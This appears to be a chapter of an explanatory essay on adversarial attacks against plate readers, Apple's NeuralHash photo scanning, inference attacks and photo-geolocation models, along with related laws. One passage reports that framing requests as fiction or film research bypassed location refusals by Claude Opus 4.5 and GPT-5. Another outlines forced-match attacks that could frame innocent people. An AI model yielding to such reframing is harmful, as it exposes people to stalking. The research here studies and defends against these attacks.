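Even before Def Con, the security writer Bruce Schneier had called such clothing "mostly security theater" in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026). He argues that nobody has reason to trust it without serious testing, and that a new version of the software may invalidate the results. He also quotes a more sympathetic view, that the clothes are a visible sign of resistance even if they don't work perfectly. That is a fair reason to wear them to a protest, as long as the wearer doesn't also rely on them to stay anonymous.

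### Plates that people can read and software cannot

A number-plate reader uses a detector to find the plate in the picture and a second model to read the characters. An attack can make the detector miss the plate or the second model misread it.

The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* reports that Benn Jordan, a musician and YouTuber, computed patterns against open plate-reading software that made it misread the plate or fail to detect it, while people could still read it easily. Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras* describes a clear decal with small dots that he showed later. The plate was legible even in the plate reader's own photographs, but the software often did not recognise it as a plate and skipped it. Neither article gives a success rate, so the demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not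 how often it would work on a passing car.

Jordan also speculated that a pattern on the plate's holder alone might be enough. Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) have since tested a similar idea in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*. They computed a printed border for one car, one plate and one open-source plate reader whose parameters they knew in full, and photographed the car from many positions in different light.

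The border reduced the number of correct readings by 49.2% across all the photographs and by 60% in full sun. At night with a camera flash, however, it increased correct readings by 35%. The plate reflects a flash strongly, so it is easy to read once the software has found it, and the border seems to have helped the software find it.

A second version of the border was designed to make the software read a particular false number, which differed from the real one by two characters. The software returned that number in 13.8% of the photographs. This is the more worrying result, because the false number may belong to another driver, who would then be billed for the toll or stopped by the police.

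The two researchers had commercial AI tools write all the code and spent less than $100 on the attack itself. They did not test the attack on commercial plate readers, and they withheld their software so that others would not adapt it. They don't expect the border to work on another plate or another system, so the study is little evidence of how it would perform against a Flock camera.

### The Florida law

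Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their border is legal in Texas because it covers no part of the plate and Texas courts have objected only to frames that hide some of the text. No court has ruled on such a border. The argument would be much harder to make in Florida.

Two sections of Florida law apply, both in their present form since October 1, 2025. Florida Senate's *Unlawful to alter motor vehicle registration certificates, license plates* (2025) gives the text of section 320.061. It forbids attaching any material "onto or around" a plate that interferes with the "legibility, angular visibility, or detectability of any feature or detail", or with the ability to record one. The new section 320.262, in Florida Senate's *License plate obscuring device prohibited; penalties* (2025), concerns devices for hiding plates, such as plate flippers. The penalties are as follows:

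| Act | Offence |
|---|---|
| Knowingly attaching material that interferes with a plate | Second-degree misdemeanor |
| Buying or possessing an obscuring device | Second-degree misdemeanor |
| Making, selling or distributing one | First-degree misdemeanor |
| Using one to help commit a crime or escape arrest for it | Third-degree felony |

A second-degree misdemeanor can mean up to 60 days in jail and a $500 fine, according to AllowedHere's *Are License Plate Covers Legal in Florida?* (2026).

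Section 320.061 appears to cover a mark that leaves the plate perfectly legible. Its conditions are joined by "or", so interfering with detectability is enough on its own, and the text doesn't limit detection to human eyes. A prosecutor could argue that a decal interferes with detectability if it makes the software miss the plate. The word "around" would also cover a printed border.

A defendant could argue that the camera did record the plate, since every character is readable in the photograph, and that only a later software step failed. This argument is reasonable against the clause about recording but weaker against the clause about detectability. The prosecutor would also have to show that the driver acted knowingly, which should protect someone who bought a used car with a strange sticker on it.

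The section on devices is less clear. It makes it a crime merely to own a "manual, electronic, or mechanical device" whose purpose is to interfere with the plate's primary features, but a lawyer could dispute whether a sticker is a device.

Louis Rossmann, a right-to-repair campaigner, argues that Florida has in effect criminalised tools that challenge surveillance, even if they hide nothing from people and play no part in a crime. The law's wording supports him, but he makes the ban sound newer than it is. In *Navigating Florida's License Plate Visibility Statutes*, a lawyer's article for the state's police chiefs, Marsey (2025) writes that the rule on obscuring plates hardly changed apart from the penalty. Before October 2025, breaking it was a traffic infraction punished by a fine.

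Officials have described narrower aims. Police agencies told reporters that the law targets tinted covers and devices that hide a plate completely from officers and cameras, according to Fox 35 Orlando's *New Florida license plate law*. Jax Today's *The hubbub over license plate frames in Florida* (2025) reports that the state's motor vehicle department issued an enforcement memo after an outcry over decorative frames. The memo accepted frames that partly cover the lettering at the top and bottom but leave the number and registration sticker clear. This may reassure a driver with Jordan's decal, but the memo does not bind courts and addresses decorative frames, while the decal's only purpose is to make plate readers fail.

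### What the cameras are for

The case for keeping number plates readable is strong. Unlike faces, plates are issued by the state so that others can identify the vehicle. Red-light cameras, toll booths and officers looking for a car all depend on them. A driver who defeats a plate reader may also escape charges that other drivers pay.

Privacy advocates object mainly to the record that many plate readings create, rather than to any single reading. Jordan says that in a city with enough cameras, the effect is much the same as "secretly sticking a GPS device on your car". The Decoder cites *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court found that location records can reveal a person's political, religious and sexual associations. The case concerned phone records, so it supports the argument about plate readers only by analogy. Swearingen gives a more personal reason. He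 felt uneasy about going to a protest because cameras might track participants.

The other complaint is that plate readers make errors. Jordan points to a family whom police held at gunpoint after one such mistake, and who later received a $1.9 million settlement. He says taxpayers paid it because Flock's contracts leave the company with almost no liability. The case counts against the cameras, but also against any pattern that makes them misread a plate as somebody else's.

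Hiding the plate may not achieve much, because police can still find a car by its other features. Schneier (2026), in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates*, quotes a report on a 2024 company presentation about what Flock calls a "Vehicle Fingerprint". Officers can search for a car by its decals, bumper stickers and roof racks, without a full plate number, and look for vehicles that seem to travel together. Flock told police that this would help them "build stronger cases with less information upfront". It helps when a witness remembers only a red pickup with a ladder rack, for example.

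A car wrap has the same problem in a worse form. It has to prevent detection every time, because a single failure logs a car that is easy to search for by description. Carscoops's writer thought he could pick the wrapped Yaris out of a million others.

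## Apple's NeuralHash and the scanning of private photographs

In August 2021, Apple proposed to check photographs that their owners may never have shown to anyone. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) points out that Apple presented three child-safety changes on one web page, which made them easy to confuse. The most disputed change would have compared photographs being uploaded to iCloud Photos, Apple's online storage, with a list of known child-abuse images. Part of the comparison would have run on the user's own phone or computer, an approach called client-side scanning.

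Another of the changes used a classifier to warn children about sexually explicit pictures in the Messages app. In its security review of both features, Apple (2021) considered what would happen if someone altered a harmless picture to fool that classifier. The child would see a warning, and the parents of a child under 13 might get a notification, but the parents could look at the picture themselves. A mistake by the photo scanner could matter far more, because its matches could lead to a report to the authorities.

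### Codes that tolerate small changes

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. With an ordinary cryptographic hash, changing a single pixel in a photograph produces a completely different code. This is useful for detecting tampering but not for finding copies of a photograph, since every resized copy would get a new code.

A perceptual hash is meant to stay the same, or nearly so, as long as the picture looks the same. Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021), in *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, suspect that this makes such hashes inherently vulnerable. If the hash changes gradually with the picture, an attacker can look for the smallest alteration that changes it enough to avoid detection.

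NeuralHash was Apple's perceptual hash. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted it from a Mac and described how it works:

1. The software resizes the photograph to 360 × 360 pixels.
2. A neural network with 1.8 million parameters turns it into an embedding z of 128 numbers. Its training moved the embeddings of altered versions of one picture together and those of different pictures apart, much as in face recognition.
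3. The software multiplies the embedding by a fixed table of numbers B, which gives 96 new numbers, y = Bz.
4. It records a 1 for each positive number and a 0 for each negative one. The result is a code of 96 bits.

Each bit records which side of a dividing plane the embedding lies on. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, (0.6, −0.2), and the software computes the first number, the second number and their sum, then writes 1 for each positive value and 0 for each negative one. The values are 0.6, −0.2 and 0.4, so the code is 101. A compressed copy with the embedding (0.5, −0.1) gets the same code, while an unrelated picture at (−0.3, 0.7) gets 011. A picture at (0.6, −0.01) lies so close to one of the planes that a tiny change could flip its second bit.

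Apple stressed that NeuralHash is not a classifier and had never been trained on abuse images. It can only detect whether two pictures are really the same one. But it is still a neural network, so an attacker with a copy can compute gradients through it.

### Thirty matches before review

Apple could not legally possess the images it wanted to find, so child-safety organisations would supply hashes of them. Apple would use only hashes that at least two organisations, under different governments, had submitted independently. The operating system would include an encrypted list of these hashes, identical for every user worldwide.

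The device would upload each photograph with an encrypted "safety voucher" containing the match result and a reduced version of the picture. The device itself would not learn the result. Some vouchers would be dummies, to stop Apple from counting an account's matches. Apple's servers could open the vouchers for matching photographs only after the account had passed a set number of matches, initially 30.

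In Apple's tests, NeuralHash produced three false matches among 100 million photographs and none among a separate 500,000 or so pornographic pictures of adults. To be cautious, Apple assumed a false match rate of one in a million, about 33 times the measured rate, and chose the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion.

Simple arithmetic shows why counting matches works so well against accidents. Suppose a library holds 100,000 photographs and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false match. The expected number of false matches is λ = 0.1, and the chance of at least k is roughly λᵏ/k!:

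| Matches required | Chance of reaching them by accident |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.5% |
| 30 | 4 × 10⁻⁶³ |

Even a library of five million photographs would reach 30 accidental matches only about once in 35 trillion cases. This estimate assumes that the matches are independent, but ten shots of the same scene will have similar hashes, so if one matches by accident, several others could too.

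None of this applies to someone who produces matches on purpose. If a method works on 91% of pictures, 33 attempts yield about 30 matches, and the attacker can check each picture on their own copy of NeuralHash before sending it. The attacker then has to make 30 matching pictures instead of one, and if they all end up in the victim's library, the chance of reaching the threshold is close to 100%.

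### Missed matches

A missed match occurs when a listed image gets a different code, so the scanner does not detect it. Struppek and colleagues tried this on 10,000 ordinary photographs and changed the code of every one. The largest change to any pixel value in a photograph averaged about half a step on a scale of 0 to 255, and the structural similarity to the original was 0.9999 out of 1.

That result should be read with care, because the group counted a single changed bit as success, and saving the picture as an ordinary file could undo changes of less than one step. But they also succeeded every time when more than half of the bits had to change. Even then, the average similarity was 0.96, so a system that tolerated a few differing bits would have been little safer.

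These were white-box tests, which are realistic for client-side scanning because the model has to be on the user's device, where an attacker can study it. Apple presented this access as an advantage, since security researchers could also inspect the code and confirm that it did only what the company promised.

Jain and colleagues tested five older perceptual hashes, including Facebook's PDQ, but not NeuralHash. They assumed a black-box attacker who could obtain the hash of any picture. They successfully altered all but one of 10,000 pictures against every algorithm and at every match threshold they tried.

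With the loosest thresholds, 73 to 100% of pictures, depending on the algorithm, needed a root-mean-square change of at most 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The group calls such changes imperceptible, but 0.10 is about 25 steps out of 255, and most of the photo-protection tests limited the change in any pixel value to 16 steps. The pictures kept their content, but a careful viewer would probably notice the changes in many of them.

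As with faces, a looser threshold, which here accepts codes that differ in more bits, makes evasion harder but flags more innocent pictures. Jain and colleagues estimated how many there would be each day on WhatsApp, whose users shared 4.5 billion images daily in 2017:

| Threshold | pHash | PDQ |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 2 million | 1 million |
| Middle | 104 million | 130 million |
| Loosest | 3.3 billion | 1.6 billion |

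The estimates assume a list of 100,000 illegal images, and larger lists gave more false alarms. They can't be used to predict how often NeuralHash would raise false alarms, because it had a far lower false-match rate in Apple's own test.

Requiring several matches doesn't solve the problem either. In a simple model, each user shared 1,000 pictures, and offenders' 1,000 included 100 illegal ones they had altered. At the thresholds Jain's group considered, the system flagged altered illegal pictures about as often as innocent ones, so offenders were hardly more likely than anyone else to reach any given number of matches.

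A missed match exposes no innocent person, but it leaves the children in the images without the protection that was supposed to justify checking everybody's photographs. These experiments, however, measure what happens when somebody deliberately alters a picture. A scanner that missed every altered picture could still catch many offenders who never alter theirs.

### Forced matches

In a forced match, the attacker alters a harmless picture so that it has the same code as a listed one. Struppek and colleagues used 20,580 photographs of dogs as a stand-in for the list and succeeded with 90.8% of 10,000 other pictures. Forcing a match required much larger changes than avoiding one. The largest change to a pixel value in each picture averaged about 40 on a scale of 0 to 255, and some pictures had conspicuous patches of colour. The average structural similarity between the original and altered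 pictures was 0.965, where 1 means identical.

Struppek and colleagues made the task easier by pairing each picture with the dog picture whose code was closest. A real attacker would also need to know codes on the list, which Apple planned to distribute only in encrypted form. They reply that governments might have access to the list and that others could reconstruct part of it.

An enemy could frame an innocent person by sending them altered pictures. An authority that controlled the scanner could also identify government critics by altering a popular protest photograph, letting it spread on social media, and learning who had saved it. In either case, the victim would see nothing suspicious on their device.

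Under Apple's design, a forced match would let the servers read only the reduced versions of matching pictures, not the victim's whole library. Most of these would be pictures the attacker had supplied, but they could include an altered copy of a family photograph that the victim wanted to keep private.

The codes can also reveal some information about the pictures. Struppek and colleagues trained a network to predict what a picture showed using only its 96-bit code. Choosing among 1,000 classes, it was right 4.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. That is too inaccurate to reveal much about a single photograph, but someone who obtained thousands of a person's codes could learn roughly what kinds of pictures they keep. Apple's encryption was meant to prevent anyone from obtaining the codes.

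### A second hash and human reviewers

Apple had anticipated forced matches. Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would run a second, independent perceptual hash on the reduced pictures. A reviewer would look at them only if this hash also matched, and would disable the account and file a report only if the pictures showed child abuse.

The second hash is a strong defense because an attacker who cannot see it has to rely on images made to fool NeuralHash also fooling the second hash. In Liu's experiments with image classifiers, targeted attacks rarely transferred from a single surrogate model. Perceptual hashes may behave differently, but the 90.8% is the success rate against the first check alone, not the chance of getting an innocent person reported.

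Struppek and colleagues accept that a hidden hash on the server would make forced matches harder, but they object that the provider would then need to be able to read the images, which weakens the promise of privacy. Under Apple's plan, the company would have been able to read only the matching pictures in accounts that had passed the threshold.

Human review also makes political misuse harder. According to Apple, to slip other images into the list, a government would need the cooperation of two child-safety organisations under different governments, and would then have to coerce the reviewers. Apple said it would refuse any such request. *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), by Hal Abelson and thirteen other security researchers, argues that once such a system existed, pressure to extend it would be enormous. A company's promise to refuse is weaker protection than a technical limit, because a law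 can override the promise.

Neither the second hash nor the reviewers would do anything about missed matches, since they examine only what NeuralHash has already flagged.

### The withdrawal and the case for detection

Apple shelved the plan in 2022 after the criticism, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026). In 2023 Apple told Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign group, that scanning everyone's stored photographs would create new openings for data thieves and could lead to demands for wider surveillance. Its critics had made a similar argument about surveillance.

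Child-protection bodies begin their argument with the scale of the abuse. Struppek and colleagues acknowledge that the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received over 21 million reports of online child sexual exploitation in 2020. *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, a statement by the EPP Group, the largest group in the European Parliament, attributes up to 99% of reports to companies' voluntary searches of their own services. In Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*, the head of the EU's police agency calls the material from these searches crucial to criminal investigations.

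The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, says that matching known images is effective, already in use and compatible with privacy. The volume of reports supports the claims that it is effective and in use. It also suggests that many offenders take no precautions, so perceptual hashing can be useful even though laboratory attacks on it almost always succeed. But most of this evidence comes from companies searching unencrypted content on their own servers, where outsiders cannot easily study the scanner and users' files do not have to be scanned on their own devices.

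Supporters of client-side scanning reply that no other method can find abuse images in end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. They may be right, and this argument is the main reason governments keep returning to the idea.

### Where European and British rules stand

European Union law ordinarily protects private messages from scanning, so companies need an exemption to search them voluntarily. In March 2026, the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending the existing exemption, according to its *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The exemption lapsed on April 3. The EPP Group claims that as many as 55,000 reports a day went missing as a result.

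The member states approved a replacement on July 23, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. It allows voluntary scanning until April 3, 2028. End-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal are exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). The exemption covers messaging services, whereas Apple had wanted to scan stored photographs.

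Negotiators are still working on permanent rules, which opponents call Chat Control. The European Commission's original 2022 proposal included encrypted messages. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), negotiators have provisionally excluded them, and the German news site netzpolitik.org concludes that client-side scanning should therefore be excluded too.

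The remaining dispute is about unencrypted content. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and adults who approach children for sex. Parliament wants searches only for known images, aimed at specific users and approved in advance. A hash can find only pictures already on a list, so finding new ones takes a classifier, which has to judge what a picture shows and can mistake an innocent family photograph for abuse.

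The member states' ambassadors were due to discuss a negotiating mandate on December 2, 2026, and the next round of talks is scheduled for December 8. The campaigner Breyer reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 security and privacy scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. If the talks fail, the temporary rules still apply until 2028.

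On November 16, 2026, the British communications regulator Ofcom published stricter rules that would require large platforms to look for abuse images, including new ones, but only in content that users share publicly. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. In *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*, the IWF welcomes the extension of hash matching to more sites, including pornography services.

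Martin reports that Ofcom said it has no power under the Online Safety Act to regulate people's devices. The rules also require platforms to ban adults who share abuse images, with exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report images they did not want. Ofcom added the exceptions because someone could send such images to harass the recipient. A similar exception would matter to a person framed with forced matches, because they would have no reason to report a harmless-looking picture.

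Britain could still require client-side scanning under section 121 of the Online Safety Act, which lets Ofcom order a company to use accredited software to find child sexual abuse images, even in private messages. The government's accuracy standards for accreditation came into force only in September 2026, and Ofcom has not announced any approved tool. If the accreditation tests cover only accidental errors, a tool could pass them and still fail on images altered to avoid a match or to cause a false one.

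## Altered data against models that infer location and other private facts

Some models infer unrecorded facts about a person from public data that correlate with those facts. Film ratings can reveal someone's gender, for example, and *Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* (2019) lists a phone's sensor readings as a way to infer its location. A person who wants to keep such a fact private can alter the data so that the model gets it wrong.

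### Changing a few app ratings

*AttriGuard* (Jia and Gong, 2018) describes software that alters a person's public ratings to mislead models that infer private facts from them. It was tested on data from 16,238 people who had each rated about 23 apps on Google Play. An attacker can train a classifier on users who disclose their city and apply it to users who don't. With 25 possible cities, a neural network predicted the right one 39% of the time, compared with 10% for always guessing the most popular city.

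AttriGuard runs on the user's side and never asks for their real city, so a break-in can't expose it. Since it doesn't know the attacker's classifier either, it trains its own classifier C and relies on transfer:

1. For each city i, the software looks for the fewest changes rᵢ to the ratings x that make C infer that city. In symbols, it minimises ‖rᵢ‖₀, the number of changed ratings, such that C(x + rᵢ) = i.
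2. It picks one of the cities at random and makes the changes for that city.

The probabilities Mᵢ in the second step should be close to a target distribution p, such as each city's share of all users, while the average number of changes stays within a budget β. The solution is

Mᵢ = pᵢ / (μ‖rᵢ‖₀ + λ)

where μ and λ are constants that make the probabilities add up to 1 and use up the budget. Suppose there are only two cities, equally common, and the classifier already infers Boston from a user's ratings. Making it infer Denver takes six changes. Without a budget, the software would choose between them by a coin flip, at an average cost of three changes. If the user accepts only 1.5 changes on average, it picks Denver a quarter of the time.

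Changing three or four ratings on average made several attacks less accurate than guessing the most popular city. Even when the attacker and the defender had trained on entirely different users, the attacker was right less than 15% of the time. Adversarial training barely helped the attacker. An attack that smoothed the ratings to remove unusual entries withstood the changes better, but it was right only 27% of the time even with no defence.

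Jia and Gong tried only this one way of detecting the changes and studied a single release of data. A user who keeps rating apps gives the attacker more to compare. The method also has a downside for other people, because the software may rate apps the user has never opened.

### MemGuard and the label it leaves alone

A year later, *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) used the same idea to protect the people whose records a model was trained on. In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to learn whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, an attacker who finds that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has cancer.

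The attack works because models tend to be more confident about records they have trained on. The attacker submits a record, receives a probability for each label, and feeds these probabilities to a second classifier, which classifies the record as a "member" or "non-member" of the training set. MemGuard perturbs the probabilities before the model returns them, turning them into an adversarial example for the attacker's classifier.

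The defender trains a membership classifier g of their own, whose output is the probability that a record is a member. For the true probabilities s, MemGuard looks for the smallest noise r that satisfies

g(s + r) = 0.5, with the same top label as before

and keeps the result a valid set of probabilities. It aims for 0.5 because an attacker who knew that the defence reversed every answer could simply reverse it back. MemGuard then adds the noise with probability

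p = min(ε / ‖r‖₁, 1)

where ‖r‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes and ε is the average distortion the model's owner accepts. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and the noise turns them into 0.70, 0.18 and 0.12. The total change is 0.50, so with ε = 0.30 MemGuard adds the noise 60% of the time. It has to stick to one choice for each record, since an attacker could otherwise repeat the query and work out the true values.

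In tests on three datasets, MemGuard reduced the accuracy of membership attacks more than earlier defences did at the same distortion. It also guaranteed that the predicted label would not change, which Jia and colleagues considered essential in medicine and finance.

That guarantee turned out to be the weak point. Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, ignored the probabilities and measured how far a record lies from the boundary between two labels. In a logistic regression with weights w and a constant b,

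distance = (w·x + b)/‖w‖

and the confidence depends on the same score, w·x + b, so the distance gives the attacker the same information. The group expected this to hold roughly for deep networks too. To measure the distance, they used HopSkipJump, the attack described earlier that finds small adversarial perturbations from labels alone. If a record needs a larger perturbation than a certain cut-off before its label changes, the attacker concludes that it was in the training data.

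This label-only attack did at least as well on images as the usual attacks that use probabilities, and MemGuard made almost no difference to it. Versions that need fewer queries also worked. They shift or rotate a picture, or add random noise, and count how often the label stays the same. On data other than images, an attack using 10,000 randomly altered queries came within four percentage points of the attacks that use probabilities.

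Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested models that overfit badly because their training sets were small, so the accuracy figures may not apply to large commercial models. But the objection to MemGuard doesn't depend on those figures, because MemGuard never changes the label and so can't hide what it reveals. The group found only two defences that worked, both applied during training: strong limits on the size of the model's weights, and differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record has much influence.

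*LDL* (2022), which proposes another defence against label-only attacks, says both MemGuard and AttriGuard fail against such attacks. This criticism is fair to MemGuard but not to AttriGuard, which alters the user's data so that the label itself is wrong.

### How accurately models locate a photograph

A photograph's location used to be hard to infer without a landmark or a GPS tag. In a widely reported case from 2019, a stalker found a Japanese singer's home partly by studying the reflections in her eyes in a selfie. A vision-language model can now make similar inferences for anyone who uploads a picture.

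Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, measured this on 525 ordinary outdoor photographs from around the world, after removing famous landmarks and anything that directly stated the location. They had the models list visual clues first, then narrow the location down from country to street with the help of web searches:

| Model | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
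| Gemini-3-Flash | 25.7% | 58.5% | 9 km |
| GPT-5-mini | 17.0% | 48.4% | 29 km |

This cost 12 to 17 cents per photograph. GPT-5-mini came within 1 km only 7.6% of the time when the group simply asked it where a picture was taken, so the instructions matter a good deal. Both models are small and cheap, and a determined stalker could use a stronger one.

Some models refuse requests to infer a location, but these refusals are easy to bypass. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 answered only 29% of direct requests for coordinates. When prompts presented the task as fiction or film research, both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 answered every time. Over 94% of the models' refusals still described the revealing clues in detail and left out only the location.

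### GeoShield

*GeoShield* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) proposed that people perturb a photograph before posting it, in a way meant to remove only the information about location. A general attack might cause the model to mistake the scene for a different one, which would also spoil automatic captions and search.

Its surrogates are three versions of CLIP, which embeds images and text in the same space. GPT-4o first describes the photograph without any geographical clues, perhaps as "a woman cycling past a row of houses". The software subtracts the embedding of this text from that of the picture, and treats what remains as the location:

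z_geo ≈ E(x) − T(description)

Here E is the image encoder and T the text encoder. GPT-4o also names objects that may give the place away, such as a television tower, and an object detector finds their regions bₖ in the picture. In simplified form, the perturbation δ should then

minimise cos(E(x + δ), z_geo) + α Σₖ cos(E(x + δ), E(bₖ)) − β cos(E(x + δ), T(description))

with no pixel value changing by more than 8 out of 255. The first two terms push the picture away from its location and its revealing objects, and the last keeps it close to the neutral description. The software computes all of this on random crops and small patches as well as on the whole picture, because a pattern computed at CLIP's usual 224 × 224 pixels loses much of its effect when enlarged.

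On 1,602 Google Street View images, GeoShield changed the share that each model located correctly as follows:

| Model | Within 1 km, before | Within 1 km, after | Within 25 km, before | Within 25 km, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.3% | 1.1% | 17.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.1% | 1.4% | 23.2% | 3.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 9.0% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 21.9% | 13.0% |

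Random noise had hardly any effect, so the protection came from the computed pattern. But it was much weaker against Gemini, and someone posting a photograph can't know which model a stranger will use on it.

GeoShield did less well in a later test by Wang and colleagues, who used the same surrogates and budget on a smaller set of Street View images. GPT-4.1 placed 16.2% of the protected images within 25 km of their true location, down from 24.2% without protection. Liu and colleagues had reported a fall to 3.6% on the same model. Wang and colleagues gave the model different instructions, which may explain part of the gap, and they also had a competing method.

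### Perturbing the photograph inside a diffusion model

Wang and colleagues argue that if a perturbation is limited in how much it can change each pixel, it will either be noticeable or fail to work. Their September 2026 method has no such limit. It uses a diffusion model to turn the photograph partly into noise, then steers the model slightly at each step as it restores the picture.

To decide where to steer, they use GeoCLIP, a model that embeds photographs and GPS coordinates in a shared space. If V(x) is the embedding of the picture and L(G′) that of a false location G′, the method tries to

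maximise cos(V(x), L(G′))

while penalising rough textures and displaced edges. GeoCLIP has a clear advantage over ordinary CLIP as a surrogate, since its training was about location and not about matching pictures to captions.

The group tested five commercial models on everyday photographs of private places with people in them. The photographs come from DoxBench, a collection limited to California:

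| Model | Within 1 km: none | GeoShield | Diffusion | Within 25 km: none | GeoShield | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.1% | 10.0% | 2.3% | 59.3% | 48.2% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.8% | 10.8% | 4.3% | 50.6% | 44.1% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% | 17.1% | 2.3% | 56.8% | 50.9% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 14.9% | 3.0% | 61.1% | 56.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 6.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 22.0% | 18.2% |

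The method hides a photograph's street well but its city much less well. At the 25 km scale, an older general-purpose attack called M-Attack did as well or better on three of the five models, though it left more visible marks. Three evaluators rated the diffusion method's pictures above 4.85 out of 5 for naturalness. Protecting one photograph took about two minutes on a powerful graphics card, compared with 38 seconds for GeoShield.

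### Purified and pooled photographs

An attacker can try to purify a protected photograph, here by adding noise and having another diffusion model redraw it. Wang and colleagues report that "substantial protection" survives this, because the model's answers still shifted 4.75 times as far as they did for unprotected photographs on GPT-5, and 1.83 times as far on Claude Opus 4.5. These ratios compare how far purified pictures moved the model's answer, not how wrong the answer was. The average errors are less reassuring:

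| Model | Unprotected, purified | Protected, purified | Protected, not purified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20 km | 50 km | 194 km |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 km | 43 km | 135 km |

Purification therefore removed most of the added error. The shifts are also hard to reconcile with the errors. If a model's answers were 20 km off before and 50 km off after, they can't have moved more than 70 km on average, yet the reported shift on GPT-5 is 130 km. The two measures must have been calculated from different sets of answers. The errors matter more to someone hiding from a stalker.

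In another test, the attacker pooled three photographs from one post. The model located each one separately, and GPT-5.4 then combined the reasoning into a single answer. This cut the average error for unprotected photographs to 9 km with GPT-5 and 5 km with Claude Opus 4.5. For protected photographs, the average errors were 124 km and 117 km.

The group stresses that these errors are 13 and 23 times the unprotected errors, larger ratios than for single photographs. But the ratios grew because pooling located the unprotected photographs so well, and pooling made the protected ones easier to locate too. On Claude Opus 4.5, the share of protected photographs located to within 25 km rose from 27% to 44%.

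This test needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Each set of photographs came from within 25 metres according to the main text, but within 25 kilometres according to the appendix, which is the scale of a city rather than a house. The group also reports using 50 sets, but one of its success rates is 25%, which would be 12.5 sets.

### Editing the clues

Shi and colleagues doubt that perturbations will keep working, because each one depends on the models it was computed for and new models appear quickly. Their method, GeoShift, instead edits the visible clues to a photo's location, such as street signs. They argue that a changed sign gives false evidence to any model that can read it.

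The GeoShift paper first examines which clues the models used. When Gemini-3-Flash guessed within 1 km of the true location, it used signs in 69% of cases and small street fixtures in 66%. Less accurate guesses relied mostly on vegetation, climate and terrain, which are hard to edit, so GeoShift leaves the landscape unchanged. A vision-language model picks a distant place with similar scenery and plans a few edits that fit that place, and an image generator makes them.

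In one example, the software edits a photograph of a ship in San Diego so that it appears to show a ship in Sydney. It changes the ship's name from *Surprise* to *Endeavour*, replaces "Berkeley" with "Sydney" and "California" with "Australia", and swaps the American flag for an Australian one. It also adds a faint watermark with a Sydney location and a date.

When Gemini-3-Flash planned the edits, the share of photographs placed within 25 km of their true location fell from 58.5% to 12.0% with Gemini-3-Flash as the attacking model and from 48.4% to 9.1% with GPT-5-mini. Gemini-3-Flash's median error rose from 9 km to 1,156 km. Compressing or resizing the pictures hardly changed the results. When an attacker who knew of the defence asked for three guesses and counted any correct one, the rates were 24% and 27%.

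These effects are larger than the diffusion method's, but the photographs, models and instructions were different. Shi and colleagues did not include any perturbation method in their comparison or test either kind of protection on a later generation of models, so their argument that edits last longer is untested.

The argument is plausible for perturbations, since Radiya-Dixit's group had seen them fail on much later image classifiers. But GeoShield's weaker results in the 2026 test are not good evidence of ageing, because the large gap appeared on GPT-4.1, which both groups had used.

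Edits may also become less effective over time for a different reason. The attacking model could still precisely locate some photographs whose edits Gemini-3-Flash had planned. In 65% of these failures, it detected contradictions among the clues and rejected the false ones. A better model should be better at this. False clues would be even easier to detect if the software gave several photographs of one place different false locations. The researchers suggest giving them all the same false location, but have not tested this.

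### A photograph that is no longer true

A perturbation leaves the sign in the picture as it was, so a person can still read it, although the diffusion method can garble small text. GeoShift deliberately makes the picture false in a way that people are not supposed to notice.

False details may not matter in a holiday snapshot, whose owner can keep the original. They matter more if the picture is later used in an insurance claim or as evidence of an accident or a police officer's conduct. The edited copy would show the wrong place and perhaps the wrong date, and anyone who discovered one false detail would have reason to doubt the rest. A false address could also lead a stalker to a stranger's home, much as a recognition system can match an altered face to a bystander.

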